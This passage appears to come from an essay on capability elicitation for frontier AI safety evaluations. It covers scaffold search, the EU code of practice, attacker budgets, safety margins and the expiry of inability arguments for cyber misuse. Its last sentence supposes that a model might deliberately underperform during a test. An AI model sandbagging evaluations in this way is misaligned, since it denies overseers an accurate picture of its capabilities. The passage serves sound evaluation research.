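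McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended these tests to software, mathematics and medicine. They used one shared scaffold and three simple methods: more tokens, automatic summaries of long histories, and repeated submissions. They present the results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve, and warn that a curve can flatten because of a time limit, a cap on steps or poor handling of long histories. An evaluator therefore has to rule these out before treating a plateau as the model's limit.

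### The European code of practice

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. The code's examples are scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering, fine-tuning and test-time compute. At a minimum, developers must get as much from the model as relevant attackers could, and match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with it.

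The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

None of the elicitation rules mentions automated scaffold search, so whether they call for it depends on what counts as state-of-the-art. There is a fair case for including it after the results of 2026, at least for agents that work through long tasks and leave detailed logs. The code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough time even for a search as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the same team also has to design the tests and analyse the results.

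The code doesn't specify how much money evaluators should assume an attacker has. Its glossary describes a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but that definition is for protecting models against theft. If evaluators assumed the same budget for elicitation, it would pay for more than forty runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine at $22,000 each.

### Company practice

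In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier benchmarks and assessments, including the system cards (reports that developers publish about new models) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the seven had allowed repeated attempts, but none had refined prompts automatically, trained the model on its own successes or searched for better workflows.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, later summarised what eight developers had reported (*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The table gives the main entries for cyber tests.

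| Model | Reported elicitation in cyber tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | flexible token limits, tools, and a scaffold that summarises long histories |
| GPT-5 | tools and up to 12 attempts per task |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | tools, prompt engineering, a scaffold, and 10 to 50 attempts |

The survey found nothing on elicitation for Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max. None of its entries for the other three developers mentions an automated scaffold search. The closest is Anthropic's report that it rewrote prompts after analysing failures in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. The survey covers 2025 models, so it can't show whether developers have added automated searches since.

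Some company policies would already allow for a scaffold search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that includes multi-agent set-ups and prompt optimisation, and that calls for effort reflecting the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave this part of the policy 75%. They wanted more detail on those resources, because without it an outsider can't tell whether the company tried hard enough.

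### An inability argument in four premises

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that developers have so far relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models couldn't cause a catastrophe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the evidence has to come from observing a model's behaviour, because models are too opaque for anyone to prove such a claim by analysis.

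Here is how a scaffold search could fit into an inability argument, with invented numbers. A developer wants to show that criminals can't use its new model to take over the networks of small companies. It offers the model only through its own servers, and it sets the danger threshold at 40% of such networks. The scaffold chosen by its search takes over 36 of 200 practice networks that the search never used, or 18%, at a cost of $10 each. The argument then has four premises:

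1. The criminals will spend at most a budget *B*, here $40 per network plus $20,000 to develop an agent.
2. The search found a scaffold at least as good as any they could find.
3. The practice networks represent the danger.
4. The best-found score of 18% plus a safety margin is below 40%.

If all four claims are true, these criminals can't reach the threshold. But if each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out a similar argument for cyberattacks. It treats each claim as either true or false, but suggests assigning probabilities to the claims in future.

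### Attacker budgets

The first premise is open to question because nobody knows how much attackers will spend. In Happe and Cito's tests, an hour of simulated attack cost only about $21 with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. States could spend far more, and their capabilities are hard to establish because, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, this information is classified.

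The developer can reply by limiting the argument to one kind of attacker. AISI and Irregular also suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that in the example the success rate is 1% at $2 per network, 18% at $10 and 24% at $40. The cost per success is then $200, $56 and $167. Criminals who don't care which company they attack would do best to spend $10 on each network.

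But someone who wants to break into one particular company can't switch to another target, and would pay $40 for the higher chance. The developer therefore has to set the budget according to the attacker's motive as well as their means. It also has to separate the cost of each attack from the cost of developing the agent, because criminals can spread the development cost over many targets or share the finished scaffold.

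### What attackers could find

Comparisons between searches give good reason to doubt the second premise, since one search often misses a design that another finds. A common stopping rule makes this problem worse. Under the cyber safety case template, evaluators should keep improving prompts and scaffolds until they see no spurious failures and returns diminish. Diminishing returns can be a poor reason to stop, as the late improvement in the Meta-Harness run showed.

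Attackers can also get help from other models. Wei and colleagues excluded such help to measure what one model contributes to the risk. That makes sense for assigning legal responsibility, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one after practising on a random 2% of the tasks. If attackers can use a strong model to design a scaffold, evaluators should use one too, while checking that the result still depends on the tested model.

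The developer has some advantages over attackers. Its evaluators can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, fine-tune it, and read complete logs of every run. Happe and Cito think attackers typically use off-the-shelf tools rather than build their own. This makes it more plausible that a well-funded search would get more out of the model than most attackers do, but one person who publishes a better tool can improve the results of everyone who uses it.

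The second premise can be partly tested. The developer could run several searches with different meta-agents, start some from the best public scaffolds, and pay an outside team to beat the result. If that team took over 26% of the same networks within the budget, the premise would be false, however thorough the search had been. If several good teams tried and failed, the premise would be more credible, though still unproven.

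### Practice tasks and real attacks

A score on practice networks predicts the score on similar practice networks, but real networks may differ in important ways. Suppose each practice network has one weakness that lets an agent in, while a typical small company has five. An agent that exploits any given weakness 18% of the time, independently of the others, would score 18% on the practice networks but get into such a company about 63% of the time (1 − 0.82^5). The model would then be well past the threshold even though its practice score was accurate. Active defenders, on the other hand, could lower the agent's success rate on real networks.

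To address this, the template links each test to a specific attacker, method and target. Human volunteers then attempt the same tasks, or experts estimate how well a given kind of attacker would do at them, so that evaluators know what a score means in practice. For example, a developer could compare the agent's results with those of a beginner and a trained apprentice. According to the template, however, volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation, and a developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks at which its model does badly. Having outside experts choose the tasks would reduce the second problem.

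Evaluators can't write practice tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the safety case if a new kind appears. This could work for attacks that develop slowly, but it makes part of the inability argument depend on a promise to react in time.

### Safety margins

The margin in the fourth premise has to cover several sources of error. In the example, the numbers might look like this:

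| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Score on unseen networks | 18 |
| Sampling error with 200 networks | 5 |
| Attackers spend $40 per network instead of $10 | 6 |
| Room left for better scaffolds | 11 |
| Danger threshold | 40 |

A margin of eleven points would have covered the gain of about five points that rival teams made on Terminal-Bench 2 between February and March 2026. It would have been too small for the 28-point change in Claude Opus 4.7's score when Starace's experiment changed the scaffold, or for the gain of more than 30 points that a hand-built design brought GPT-5 on questions about investors' trades. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in one test, and a new scaffold raised this to 71% in a single attempt.

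These examples show that a low score can still greatly underestimate what a model can do. An agent may fail most tasks because of one problem that a better tool would fix. Evaluators should therefore read the failed runs to find out what stopped the model before they add a margin. An eleven-point margin is more credible if the failures come from many different reasoning mistakes than if half of them come from output the agent couldn't read.

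Under the European Commission's code, a safety margin has to account for possible under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to set the margin. For each older model, evaluators could compare the score from their search at the time with the best score anyone later got from the same model and budget. If they had 19 such gaps and the next model was like the earlier ones, the chance that its gap would be larger than all 19 would be 1 in 20, so the largest past gap would be a reasonable margin.

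The best later score is only a lower bound, so the true gaps may be larger, and the next model may respond differently to scaffolds. But a record of past errors would be a much better basis for a margin than a round number, and evaluators could start one by rerunning their searches on models whose later scores are known.

### Expiry dates

A safety margin shrinks as people find better scaffolds and computing gets cheaper. Suppose that in the example better scaffolds add one point a month, and the price of running the model halves within the first six months. At half the price, the same money buys twice as many tokens, which adds three points. Together these changes would use up nine of the eleven points in six months, and the rest would be gone by the eighth month. The developer could then offer the argument as valid for six months and repeat the search before it expires.

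The European code has a similar schedule. Developers must normally update the safety report for their most capable models at least every six months. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold, and revise the report if any of those conditions occurs. The code lists access to new tools and more inference compute as possible grounds for an update. A scaffold that brings the same model close to the threshold would be an obvious addition.

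An expiry date helps only if the developer can act on it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. According to the template, the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to, so the plan should be settled before release. If the weights have been published or stolen, people can keep using their copies after the date has passed. The argument would then have to cover every scaffold that attackers might build while the model is still useful to them, and no scaffold search comes close to supporting that.

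### Lower bounds and temporary upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. They are right about the achievable maximum, since the best score found is only a lower bound on it. The opposing view, which the European code and OpenAI's policies partly share, is that a company can still make a decision if it tests hard, adds a margin and checks again later.

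These positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, provided they are better than attackers at finding its dangerous capabilities. To do this, evaluators need to know only what humans can get from the model, which may be well below the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that current evaluations very probably did not meet this condition, and that attackers with published or stolen weights would be nearly as able as evaluators to find these capabilities.

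Scaffold search could help evaluators meet the condition for a model that stays on the developer's servers, if the claim covers only attackers with modest resources and only a few months. A test with one attempt, a fixed prompt and a small token limit clearly can't meet it, because Wei and colleagues showed how much capability an attacker can add for less than $36. Nobody outside government can say whether the evaluators' search was better than a state attacker's.

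Limiting the search to an attacker's budget makes sense only when assessing misuse. That budget doesn't constrain a model that acts on its own, and a model that searches for scaffolds for its own use might deliberately underperform during a test.
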